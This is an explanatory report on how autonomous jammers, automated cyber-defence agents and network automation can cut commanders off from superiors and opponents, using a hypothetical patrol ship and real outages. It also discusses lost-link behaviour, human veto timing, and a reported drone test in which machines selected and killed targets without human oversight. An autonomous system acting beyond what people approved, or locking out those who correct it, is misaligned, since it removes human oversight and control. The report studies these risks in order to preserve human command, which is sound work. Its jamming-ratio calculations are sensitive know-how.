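# Keeping human command in a crisis when autonomous systems cut communications

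## The three kinds of communication a crisis commander needs

Human command in a crisis depends on people being able to reach one another and the machines they direct. An autonomous system, once activated, chooses and carries out some actions without further human input, and some of these systems can break those connections. For example, a jammer floods radio frequencies that its own side also uses. Network-defence software disconnects part of a network flagged as compromised, which also cuts off the people who work there. A drone switches off its own radio to avoid being located. Even when the machine works exactly as its designers intended, its operators may lose the means to tell superiors, allies or an opponent what is going on.

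*JP 3-85*, the US military's joint doctrine on electromagnetic spectrum operations (2020), says commanders depend on the spectrum for command and control, especially the radio, microwave and optical bands. Civil users crowd those bands and enemies contest them. The doctrine attributes most degradation of systems to interference, which may be deliberate or accidental.

### A patrol ship loses contact

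In a hypothetical case, a small patrol ship is on station near a disputed sea boundary. It carries an autonomous anti-drone jammer, a gun, a short-range voice radio and one satellite terminal, which is its only long-range link. The captain reports to fleet headquarters through the terminal. The opposing commander is ashore, well over the horizon. The two sides have agreed on an emergency telephone number, which the captain would also call through the terminal.

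One night several drones approach. The jammer detects their radio signals and starts transmitting to cut the drones off from their pilots. Its transmissions spill into the band in which the ship's satellite terminal receives. A satellite signal is very faint when it reaches a ship, and the jammer is a few metres from the antenna, so the terminal loses the satellite. Such terminals commonly stop transmitting when they can no longer receive, so the ship can neither send nor receive over the network.

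Two drones keep coming on a pre-set course, and the captain orders the gun crew to fire. Jamming works on receivers, so the drones can't take commands but can still send video, and the last pictures to reach the shore show the ship's gun firing. The captain knows that the shots were defensive, but fleet headquarters knows only that the ship has stopped answering, and the opposing commander has a few seconds of video with no explanation. The captain could order the jammer off and would probably regain the satellite link within minutes, but more drones are in the air, and their pilots would regain their link too.

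The physical mechanism in this case, jamming one's own side, has precedents. Army Times' *Pentagon updates electronic warfare handbook with new cross-branch approach* reports that US forces inadvertently jammed friendly systems when they used blunt jamming tools against roadside bombs during the counterinsurgency campaigns of the past two decades. *JP 3-85* also mentions the risk of such "friendly fire" incidents in its discussion of satellites. The rest of the case, in which the machine starts jamming by itself and somebody then has to account for gunfire, is extrapolation.

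Equipment like the ship's jammer may soon reach US units faster. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to shorten approvals for counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It calls for quicker spectrum approvals and lets officials clear a system provisionally when testing indicates low or manageable risk. The memo does not change the rules on operational use, but a hurried spectrum approval could miss that a jammer interferes with its own side's radios.

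### Control link, reporting channel, outside channel

"Losing communications" can mean losing any of three connections, and the captain has lost only two of them.

The control link is the connection an operator uses to monitor and direct a machine. On the patrol ship it is a cable from a console on the bridge to the jammer, and it works all night. The officer at the console can see which frequencies the jammer is covering and can stop it.

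The reporting channel is the connection through which an operator or local commander reports to superiors and receives orders. Without it, the captain cannot explain the situation to fleet headquarters, and will not hear if headquarters learns that the drones belong to a neutral coastguard or that a ceasefire starts at midnight.

The outside channel connects a commander to commanders outside their own chain of command, whether allies, other agencies or an opponent. For the captain, it is the emergency telephone number. It fails together with the reporting channel because both run through one terminal, although a list of the ship's contacts would show them separately.

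Changing one detail of the story makes a different connection fail. If the console freezes while the jammer is transmitting on a band that the satellite terminal does not use, the captain loses the control link and cannot stop the jammer, but can still call both headquarters and the opposing commander to tell them so. If the opposing commander is instead aboard a ship within sight, listening on short-range radio, the outside channel still works without the satellite, and the captain can explain the gunfire to the opponent but not to fleet headquarters. If the satellite link holds but nobody answers the emergency number, only the outside channel has failed.

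Outside channels can also fail for administrative reasons. *JP 3-85* warns commanders that in a domestic disaster, the federal, state, local and tribal authorities that must coordinate may, by law, have equipment that operates in different frequency bands. The agencies may therefore be unable to talk to each other, even if all their radios work and each can reach its own headquarters.

### What a human in the loop controls

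Electronic attack is the use of electromagnetic energy to degrade or block an opponent's equipment, most commonly by jamming. *JP 3-85*, which uses the term "electromagnetic attack" instead, defines it more broadly to include lasers, high-power microwaves and missiles that home on radar. It calls an attack defensive when it is meant to stop an enemy from using the spectrum to target, guide or trigger weapons. The patrol ship's jamming is defensive in this sense.

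These definitions depend on intent. The same transmission cuts off the drones and knocks out the satellite terminal, but nobody aimed it at the terminal, so under the doctrine the second effect is unintentional interference. An opponent who picks up the transmission can measure its frequency and strength but can only guess at the captain's purpose until somebody explains it.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose targets and act against them with no more input from an operator after somebody has switched it on, which is narrower than the general definition of an autonomous system. The directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so the jammer plausibly falls under it. Many autonomous weapons must pass a senior review before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts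 those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The superseded 2012 edition gave "some forms of electronic attack" as its example of the exempted kind. Exempted weapons still need legal review and testing. The wording may change soon, since Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) reports that a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

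Most public debate about such weapons instead uses terms based on "the loop". An opinion article in The Cipher Brief on Ukraine's use of military AI gives their usual meanings, and the jammer can illustrate each.

- **Human in the loop:** the machine acts only after a person approves the action. The jammer detects a drone and proposes a frequency to jam, and it transmits only when the officer at the console presses a key.
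- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The jammer starts transmitting as soon as a drone comes within five kilometres, and the officer can cancel.
- **Human out of the loop:** the machine acts with no person able to approve or stop the action at the time. A drone hops to a new frequency and the jammer follows within thousandths of a second, before the officer could have read the display.

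One jammer could do the second and third of these within the same minute, so the labels suit single actions better than whole machines. The labels also depend on how people choose to run a machine. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop.

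Writers define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) uses "in the loop" for a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" for one who controls only its planning. An officer who can switch a jammer on and off but does not approve each transmission is in the loop by that definition, but on the loop if being in the loop requires approving each action. Official policy offers little help. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Anyone judging a system is better off asking what the operator can see, approve and stop, and how quickly.

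Speed matters because a formal approval step can provide little control when people must decide quickly. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers platform identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and that people validate the targets. At that peak rate, staff working around the clock would receive a new target about every 50 seconds.

But even perfect human control of the jammer would not help the captain report. At the strictest setting, the officer approves every transmission, understands the display and can stop the jammer at any moment, but the terminal still loses the satellite and the captain still cannot explain the gunfire to anyone ashore. If the console freezes while the jammer is on a band that does not affect the satellite, the human is out of the loop, yet the captain can tell headquarters what has happened and ask the opposing commander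 to keep the drones away. The loop labels describe only the control link, not the reporting channel or the outside channel.

The Pentagon directive has a similar limit, because its interface requirements cover only communication between the operator and the machine. The interface must show operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive defines failure as a loss of the system's intended functionality, and lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes. By that definition, a jammer that stops the drones but also cuts off its own ship has arguably not failed, unless its designers included the ship's communications in its requirements.

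Accountability rules would help a later inquiry, but they would not fill the gap during the crisis. The Cipher Brief article argues that militaries must build responsibility for civilian harm and the documentation of intent into a system from the start. Investigators could then use a log in the patrol ship's computer to establish months later that the shots were defensive, but fleet headquarters and the opposing commander have to decide how to interpret them that night.

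### Four causes of silence

Fleet headquarters, meanwhile, calls the ship and gets no reply. Four quite different conditions would produce that result.

| Condition | Situation aboard | Evidence that headquarters might find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked channel | The crew is trying to report, but interference covers the link | An aircraft or another ship detects strong jamming near the ship's position |
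| Destroyed unit | No crew or no equipment remains to send a report | Wreckage, a distress beacon, or no emissions where there should be some |
| Chosen radio silence | The captain has stopped transmitting to avoid detection | A plan or order that provides for silence at that hour; a sighting of the ship under way |
| Working channel that nobody answers | The terminal receives messages, but nobody reads them or replies | The satellite operator still sees the terminal on the network |

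Radio silence is ordinary practice. *JP 3-85* calls it emission control and lists it among the ways to protect a force's emissions from observation. Forces have good reason to use it because some US adversaries have invested in systems that can locate and target them by their emissions, according to Army Times. But if a ship sinks during a planned silence, headquarters may not suspect a loss until the ship's next report is due.

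The US doctrine publication *JP 3-85* calls for interference to be reported immediately so that specialists can diagnose the source. But the patrol ship would have to send that report over the blocked link. Help would have to come from outside, and the doctrine does list locating emitters that jam satellite links among the tasks of spectrum forces. In this case the search would lead to the ship's position, because its own jammer is blocking the link. Staff who know which bands that jammer covers would take this as a sign that the ship is afloat and fighting, but others might conclude that an enemy jammer is next to it.

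An unanswered channel is easy to overlook because every technical indicator shows that it is working. The radio operator may have left to fight a fire, the message may have gone to a mailbox that nobody watches at night, or the captain may have decided not to reply. Headquarters needs a second person aboard whom it can call, because more radios would not solve any of these problems.

The right response differs in each case. If the channel is blocked, headquarters should try another route. If the ship has been destroyed, it should send rescuers, and if the ship has chosen to stay silent, it should usually wait. A headquarters that mistakes a blocked channel for a sunk ship may retaliate for an attack that never happened. The opposing commander calling the emergency number has to consider the same four possibilities with less information. That commander doesn't know whether the ship's orders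 provide for silence or which bands its jammer covers.

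## Finding out how an autonomous system could cut off its own operators

Fleet headquarters will struggle to diagnose the patrol ship's silence while it lasts. Its planners can do much of that work before the ship sails by finding out which of their own machines could block which channels. They can do this on paper in three steps.

1. List every channel, by its physical route as well as by the name of the contact. Include whatever the route needs in order to work, such as an antenna, a power supply, a login server and the service that turns names into network addresses.
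2. For each channel, list every automated action that can affect it.
3. For each action, name the person who could reverse it, and ask whether that person depends on the channel that the action has just cut.

If the answer in step 3 is yes, the machine can lock out the person who is supposed to correct it, and the outage may last until somebody travels to the equipment. Planners should also record how long each reversal would take, since headquarters may have only minutes to interpret the ship's silence.

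Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong because many of the entries are safety features, which are less obvious than a jammer. Examples include a satellite terminal that stops transmitting when it loses the satellite and a health check that takes a faulty server out of service. The actions that matter most for command fall under three mechanisms: jamming, automated cyber defence and automated network management.

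### Jamming that spills onto friendly receivers

No transmitter keeps all its power within its intended band, so some of the patrol ship's jamming reaches neighbouring frequencies. If this stray power is strong enough compared with the signal meant for a friendly receiver, the receiver cannot recover the message.

Planners can estimate the danger with the jamming-to-signal ratio, which compares the strength of the two signals on arrival. In free space, where nothing blocks or reflects the waves, received power falls with the square of the distance. If both transmitters have equal antennas and spread their power over the same bandwidth, the other terms cancel and leave:

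jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Suppose the captain replaces the jammer on deck with a 10-watt model on an uncrewed boat 500 metres away. The ship's radio operator is listening to a second patrol boat, 5 kilometres away, which has a 5-watt radio and could relay messages to headquarters. The jammer has twice the power of the patrol boat's radio and is a tenth as far away, so the ratio of jamming to signal at the ship is 2 × 10², or 200. Engineers would write this as 23 decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of 200).

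If the ship's radio can tolerate a ratio of only 100, the operator loses the second boat. Rearranging the formula gives the distance at which the jammer would be just far enough away:

minimum jammer distance = 5,000 m × √(10 ÷ (5 × 100)) ≈ 710 m

Halving the jammer's power and leaving it at 500 metres would work equally well. Either way the margin is thin. An uncrewed boat moving at 10 metres per second would go from 710 metres back to 500 in about 20 seconds. If the second patrol boat moves out to 10 kilometres, the minimum distance doubles to 1.4 kilometres, even with no change to the jammer.

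A radio needs special protection, such as spreading its signal over a wide band, to tolerate jamming 100 times stronger than the wanted signal. Opponents rarely share protected equipment, so the captain would probably have to use an ordinary marine radio to talk to an opposing ship. If that radio tolerates jamming no stronger than the wanted signal, and the opposing ship also transmits 5 watts from 5 kilometres away, the jammer must be at least 7.1 kilometres away for the link to work. The link to the opposing ship may well fail while the radio link to friendly ships still works.

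Jamming is worst at the receiver nearest the jammer. The second patrol boat is roughly as far from the jammer as from the ship, so the ratio there is only about 2, and its crew can still hear the captain. The captain could therefore report without hearing an acknowledgement. The ship's satellite terminal doesn't allow this, because it stops transmitting once it can't receive.

With the jammer back on deck, 5 metres from the radio's antenna, the formula gives a ratio of two million. Even if only a thousandth of the jammer's power falls in the radio's channel, the ratio is 2,000. The formula is rough at such short range, and it leaves out the hull, reflections from the sea and a satellite dish's greater sensitivity in one direction. Planners can use it to rule out bad arrangements, but they need measurements aboard before approving any arrangement.

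Friendly jamming is common. General John Hyten, then head of US Air Force Space Command, said in late 2015 that jamming had interrupted data from US satellites to the ground 261 times that year. According to Breaking Defense's *US Jammed Own Satellites 261 Times; What If Enemy Did?* (2015), he guessed that adversaries had caused none of these cases and said the cause was "almost always self-jamming" by US radars or radios, but he admitted that the military knew too little about what its own forces were doing in the spectrum. Deliberate jamming can also be hard to tell from accidental interference, according to CSIS's *Satellite Jamming*. A captain who loses the satellite link during a drone attack might well blame the drones' operators even if friendly equipment caused the loss.

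US jammers used during the campaigns against roadside bombs disrupted friendly radios, the wireless links to drones and ground robots, and electronics on nearby aircraft, according to *Electronic Weapons* (2009), from the military news site StrategyPage. Soldiers could therefore lose the control link to a robot and their reporting channel at the same time. StrategyPage says that specialists had solved most of the major problems by 2009 and that troops could fall back on hand signals. A ship whose headquarters is over the horizon could not use hand signals to reach it.

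Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the closest known parallel to the patrol ship. In the first days, Russian jamming disrupted Ukrainian air-defence radars and communications, but also Russia's own communications. Business Insider, citing a British think tank, reports that this became so severe that Russian troops had to stop jamming Ukrainian communications. People evidently controlled that jamming, since they could stop it.

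A ship's communications can also interfere with its defences. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine Exocet missile hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. Hansard (1986) records a minister telling Parliament that Sheffield's satellite communications had interfered with its warning receiver, so it missed the warning signals that HMS Glasgow detected. A designer could prevent this by having software switch off the satellite link whenever the ship needs to listen for missiles. But that software would cut the reporting channel at the start of an attack without jamming anything, so it also belongs on the list in step 2.

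The US Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) includes instructions for a stop-jamming message, which calls off friendly jamming, along with a form for reporting interference and a drill for troubleshooting it. In step 3, planners should check which radio would carry the stop-jamming message, because it may never arrive if the jammer covers the frequency its own crew listens on.

Adaptive jammers could reduce these accidents, as long as they can recognise friendly signals. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (2025) describes jamming signals with gaps at the frequencies that friendly transmitters are using, and shows that these signals can spare those transmitters while still degrading a hostile radar. The method depends on first identifying who is friendly, and the paper leaves the use of AI for that stage to later work. A satellite terminal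 that is only receiving is especially hard to identify because it transmits nothing for the jammer to detect, and the signal from its satellite is faint. Someone would have to enter its frequency by hand on a list of protected frequencies.

Such a list can go out of date if the friendly radio is adaptive too. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a radio that learns by trial and error which channel, power level and type of signal will carry the most data under jamming. The jammers it faces interfere only when they detect a transmission. A ship could plausibly carry both a radio and a jammer like these. If the radio moves to a channel that the jammer's software does not recognise as friendly, the jammer might follow it there, and planners who checked the two separately would miss the problem.

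There appears to be no public case of a military system's autonomous jamming cutting off its own commanders during a crisis. Armed forces have good reasons not to publicise one, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that it has never happened. The patrol ship scenario is still an inference from well-understood physics, documented accidents with conventional jammers and the spread of automation.

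### Automated cyber defence that isolates a network segment

Security software often responds to an intrusion by isolating the affected computers, or blocking their connections to the rest of the network. A person can do this by hand, but an attacker may spread faster than people can react, and researchers are building agents that decide for themselves. Suppose fleet headquarters runs such an agent on the night of the drone attack.

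1. The agent detects unusual logins on a workstation in the operations room and isolates it.
2. Similar activity appears on neighbouring machines, so the agent isolates the whole network segment.
3. That segment also carries the server that receives messages from ships and the watch officers' internet telephones.
4. The agent sends an alert to the administrator on call, whose mailbox and remote login both run through the isolated segment.

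Even if the patrol ship's satellite link worked perfectly, the captain's report would reach nobody. The administrator could undo the isolation in seconds from a working console, but may not know that anything has happened.

Designers accept some of this risk because waiting is also dangerous. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a system of cooperating defence agents, points out that an agent acting earlier has weaker evidence and may disrupt legitimate work by mistake. People may also undervalue early action because they don't see the attacks it prevents. *BlueSTAR* concludes that the agent must recognise where its authority ends and report to the operator with enough context for a person to finish the job. In the headquarters example, the agent sends its report over the network it has just cut.

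How readily an agent isolates a machine depends on the penalty its designers set for doing so. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested agents on a cyber range, a network built for practice and experiments. Each type of computer had scores from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The agent received a penalty equal to the confidentiality score when an attacker read data on a computer, and equal to the integrity score when an attacker altered data. Shutting down an application carried a penalty equal to the full availability score. Restricting the computer's connections carried half that penalty, on the assumption that it does less damage.

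By default, isolating a computer carries half the penalty of shutting it down. That is reasonable for many computers, because someone sitting at an isolated workstation can still use it. But a server that only passes messages to and from the outside is useless without its connections, so isolating it should carry the same penalty as shutting it down. Suppose such a server scores 3 for confidentiality, 3 for integrity and 4 for availability. Over a single time step, an attack that reads and alters its data carries a penalty of 6, and isolation carries a penalty of 2. If isolation would certainly stop the attack, it lowers the expected penalty whenever the chance of a successful attack exceeds one in three. If isolation carried the full penalty of 4, the chance would have to exceed two in three. The default could therefore lead the system to cut off a headquarters at half the probability of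 attack that should be required.

The cost function has no separate term for whether commanders can still talk to one another. Designers would have to include that in the availability scores, which in this experiment came from the outside party that had also designed the network's functions. Command staff who rely on a server should ask who scored it and whether that person knew what the server does in a crisis.

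Isolation can also last longer than planners expect. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, a 2025 paper, gives a simulated defender two actions that mimic unplugging a computer from the network and plugging it back in, with a penalty for the disruption. In one example, the defender isolates a compromised computer so that the attacker can't use it to reach a neighbouring one, but the attacker still has access to it when the defender reconnects it. A cautious agent may therefore keep a machine isolated until somebody cleans it, and *BlueSTAR* identifies this as a point where the agent has to involve its operator. If the operator can only clean the machine remotely, neither the agent nor the operator can end the isolation safely.

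For step 3, planners should ask the supplier how an "undo" command reaches an isolated computer. Some products may leave one connection open for this, but planners still have to check that an administrator can reach the other end.

### Automated network management that withdraws routes or addresses

Computers need two kinds of information to reach one another. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. Networks use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can deliver traffic to. Large organisations automate updates to both because the entries change too often for people to manage. If the software deletes an entry, a working server can become unreachable.

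#### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the company's private network linking its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that someone had issued a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity, and that it took down every backbone connection. An automated audit tool should have stopped the command but failed to because of a bug. The exact command and the bug remain unknown, and the company declined to add to its published account when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool.

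A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers sit in smaller facilities around the world, and each stops advertising its address through BGP if it can't reach the data centres, because that usually means its own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, all the servers lost contact with the data centres and withdrew their addresses. They were still running, but nobody on the internet could find them. The rule was sensible for a fault at one site, but its designers had not provided for every site losing contact at once.

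Facebook's account gives no clock times, but *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, gives the times observed at Cloudflare, a company that runs a public DNS service. Facebook sent a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and by about 15:50 the name facebook.com no longer worked. Routing activity resumed at around 21:00, the name worked again at 21:20, and by 21:28 Facebook appeared to be back on the internet after an outage of almost six hours.

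Much of that time was spent getting engineers to the equipment. They couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Their out-of-band access, a separate route for managing equipment when the main network fails, was also down, and Facebook does not say why. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them and the machines were hard to modify even in person. Facebook later said these security measures were worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

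A person gave the original command, so the machine did not cut off its operators entirely by itself. But it withdrew the addresses automatically, and the engineers depended on the network they were trying to repair. Planners could have found that dependence in advance by asking the question in step 3.

#### AWS, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations, and many of its own services rely on a database called DynamoDB. In October 2025, software that maintains DynamoDB's addresses in northern Virginia deleted all of them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a race condition, an error that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order.

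One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, and they run independently so that one can fail without stopping the others. On the night of the outage, they interfered with one another:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, began to apply it and then ran into unusual delays.
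2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor overwrote that latest plan with its own much older one. It did not repeat its check, so nothing stopped it.
4. The faster Enactor, which was now clearing out obsolete plans, deleted the old plan that had just come into use. All the addresses disappeared with it.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

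| Pacific time, 19–20 October | Time since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | 0 | New connections to DynamoDB begin to fail |
| 12:38 am | 50 min | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 am | 1 h 27 min | Temporary fixes restore key internal tools |
| 2:25 am | 2 h 37 min | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 2:40 am | 2 h 52 min | Customers can connect to DynamoDB again |
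| 5:28 am | 5 h 40 min | New virtual servers start to launch again, with limits |
| 2:20 pm | 14 h 32 min | The disruption ends |

AWS's engineers lost some tools but kept enough access to make the repair, which may be one reason they restored the addresses in under three hours. The knock-on failures took much longer to fix. Reconnections overloaded the system that manages AWS's physical servers so badly that it stopped making progress, and engineers had no established procedure for that situation.

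Customers also could not open or read support cases for almost three hours. The support centre had switched to another region as designed, but a system that supplies account information was returning invalid answers, which blocked legitimate users. The designers had planned for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return wrong answers. Similarly, a backup that starts only when the main route stops responding will not start if that route is still returning wrong answers.

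heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the fault also disabled the Signal messenger for hours. A crisis team that ran its main system on AWS and kept Signal as a seemingly independent backup could have lost both, so the list in step 1 has to show which company hosts each channel.

#### When the defence keeps running and the console goes dark

An outage at SentinelOne, a company that sells automated security software, involved both a network fault and a loss of human oversight. On 29 May 2025, the creation of a new account triggered a control system that the company was phasing out. That system compared the network's settings with its own records, found differences and replaced the network's routes with an empty list. SentinelOne (2025) puts the deletion at 13:37 UTC. Engineers received their first alerts 13 minutes later and found the missing routes at 14:27. They had to restore some of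 the routes manually and finished at 20:05.

For most of that time, customers' security teams could not log in to the management console. The software on their computers kept detecting and blocking threats, because SentinelOne designs it to work without a constant connection or human involvement. This protected the customers, but if the software had isolated an important computer by mistake, the security teams would have had trouble discovering and correcting the error.

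SentinelOne was also slow to inform its customers. It posted a notice on its customer portal after 73 minutes but did not email all customers until 18:27, almost five hours after the routes disappeared. The company blamed gaps in its internal notification process and the lack of a well-known status page independent of its production systems.

### Applying the procedure to the patrol ship

The table applies steps 2 and 3 to four automated actions that could affect the ship. The equipment is hypothetical, so the answers show what planners should look for.

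| Automated action | Channel lost | Who could reverse it | Does that person depend on the lost channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jammer transmits in the satellite terminal's band | Reporting and outside channels | The officer at the jammer's console, by cable | No |
| Security software aboard isolates the terminal's router | Reporting and outside channels | An administrator ashore, through the terminal | Yes |
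| Software ashore deletes the address of the message server | Reporting channel | Network staff ashore, who log in by name | Yes, if their login uses the deleted records |
| The jammer's console locks after a failed self-check | Control link | A sailor at the jammer's power switch | No, if the sailor can get to it |

The security software is a worse problem than the jammer, although the jammer looks like the most dangerous machine aboard. The captain can reverse the jammer's effect without calling anyone, even if the drones are a good reason to leave it on, but nobody aboard can undo what the security software does. Giving someone on the ship the password and training to reconnect the router would fix that, though it would also give an intruder another account to steal.

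Planners should repeat the exercise whenever equipment or software changes. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes how a dependence of this kind crept into a system designed to avoid it. A scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs, had come to manage a service that it needed to run. When a faulty update made the scheduler stop programs incorrectly, it stopped that service and then failed too. The engineers could not reverse the update in the normal way because that also required the scheduler. They recovered with separate tools that work without it, and the fault affected only one data centre because Meta introduces changes in stages.

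## Deciding what a machine may do when its operator cannot reach it

Some communication links will fail even after planners have listed them all, along with every automated action that could cut them. Designers and commanders therefore have to decide in advance what a machine may do while nobody can reach it. Their answer should depend on how soon the machine could do something irreversible and how soon a person could stop it.

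### The timing test

A person who supervises a machine that acts by itself can prevent a mistake only if:

time to notice + wait for the link + time to decide + time to transmit < time until the machine does something irreversible

How easily a mistake can be undone depends on the action. A camera drone that takes a wrong turn can turn back, but a drone that has dived into a boat can't. Jamming falls in between. The officer at the console can switch the jammer off at once, but the captain may already have lost the one minute in which an explanation would have helped.

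Suppose the patrol ship also operates an armed drone beyond the horizon. The drone's signals reach the ship through a relay aircraft, which is in range for 30 seconds every 5 minutes. When the drone finds a target, it sends a notice and attacks 20 seconds later unless the operator vetoes the attack.

An operator who decided instantly could stop the attack if the link was already open or opened within 20 seconds. That holds for 50 seconds of each 300-second cycle, or one case in six. The mean wait for the link is about two minutes, because the link is closed 90% of the time and, when closed, takes another 135 seconds on average to open.

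The time an operator needs to decide lowers the odds of a timely veto, because the link has to carry the notice out and the veto back. If the operator takes 10 seconds, the notice must arrive at least 10 seconds before the link closes and at least 10 seconds before the attack. Only notices sent in the first 20 seconds of the open period, or in the 10 seconds before it opens, arrive in time, which is 30 seconds out of 300, or one case in ten. Each extra second the operator takes removes two seconds from the usable part of the cycle.

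The supplier could still describe this drone as having a human on the loop, since a person watches it and has a veto button. To guarantee that a veto arrived in time, the drone would have to wait 280 seconds before attacking (270 for the longest gap in the link and 10 for the decision), and few moving targets would still be there after that wait.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require a five-second window for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive it, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that an operator with less time may approve attacks without judging them. But the window helps only if it starts when the notice reaches the operator. In the relay example, even an operator who decided in exactly five seconds could stop the attack in only two cases out of fifteen.

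The alternative default is for the drone to attack only if the operator approves. The same poor link would then prevent at least nine attacks in ten, instead of letting nine in ten go ahead unsupervised. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues for this default in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He points out that if a machine acts unless somebody objects, any action it completes before a person can intervene is in practice unauthorised. He would make the machine pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation did not arrive in time. Reversible actions, such as changing position or collecting sensor data, could go ahead without authorisation.

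Failing to act can also do irreversible harm, such as when a missile is heading for the ship. For this reason, ARI exempts defensive systems, and the timing test is hardest to pass where people most want automation.

An American Patriot air-defence battery faced this problem during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, it shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot's software classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The jet's identification equipment, which was probably faulty, did not answer the battery's electronic query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

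The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board of inquiry concluded that a wider picture of the airspace would have helped them. It counted the battery's isolation among several contributory causes, which also included classification rules that were too broad and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

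This is the best-documented case of its kind because there was an official inquiry, but it only partly resembles the case of the patrol ship. People decided to fire, and their communications were weaker because equipment was late, not because of anything a machine did. The timing problem is the same, however. A minute is very little time to pass a question by voice through another unit, have somebody check it and get an answer.

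### What a machine does when its link drops

Lost-link behaviour is what a machine is programmed to do when its control link fails. The main options range from doing nothing to choosing new targets.

| Behaviour | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine does no further harm, and engineers can test the behaviour easily | Aircraft cannot simply stop, and an opponent could disable the machine by jamming it |
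| Return | The crew gets the machine and its recordings back | The machine abandons its task, and an opponent could follow it home |
| Hold | The machine can resume as soon as the link recovers | It uses up fuel, makes an easy target and may alarm the other side by lingering |
| Continue an approved task | Jamming alone cannot defeat the machine | The machine cannot hear a recall, a correction or news of a ceasefire |
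| Choose new targets | The machine can keep fighting a mobile enemy under constant jamming | No person has judged the target, and nobody can stop a repeated mistake |

Designers can combine these, for instance by having a drone hold for some minutes and then return. Somebody must then decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. The drone with the relay aircraft is out of contact for 270 seconds in every cycle even when everything is working, so a four-minute timer would make it return every cycle.

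The right fallback also depends on why the link failed. In the previous section, the captain moved the jammer to an uncrewed boat 500 metres away. If that jammer drowns out the boat's own control link, a boat set to "continue an approved task" will keep jamming its own operator until its fuel or battery runs out, whereas stopping the task would restore the link within seconds. When any machine that carries a jammer loses its link, its software should first check whether the machine's own transmissions are the cause.

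The case for letting machines continue after losing contact rests mostly on expectations about the next war. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises US forces to assume that an opponent will deny or degrade their connections through jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. If all of a force's drones stop or return to base when jammed, the force could lose the use of them on the first day.

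Continuing an approved task can be hard to distinguish from choosing new targets. A machine ordered to sink three boats that its operator has marked is plainly carrying out an approved task. If the order is to sink any fast boat inside a ten-kilometre square, the machine selects the targets, even though a person approved the order. Pentagon policy sets the limit at a "specific target group", which can be a particular flotilla but not a general class or type of target.

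Drones may already have crossed this line, but the evidence is thin. In a 2024 test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, drones reportedly had full authority to select, strike and kill targets without human oversight. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who works in the industry that builds such drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially maintains that it fields no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. The journal also notes that flying without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine, so a drone's silence before a strike does not show who chose the target.

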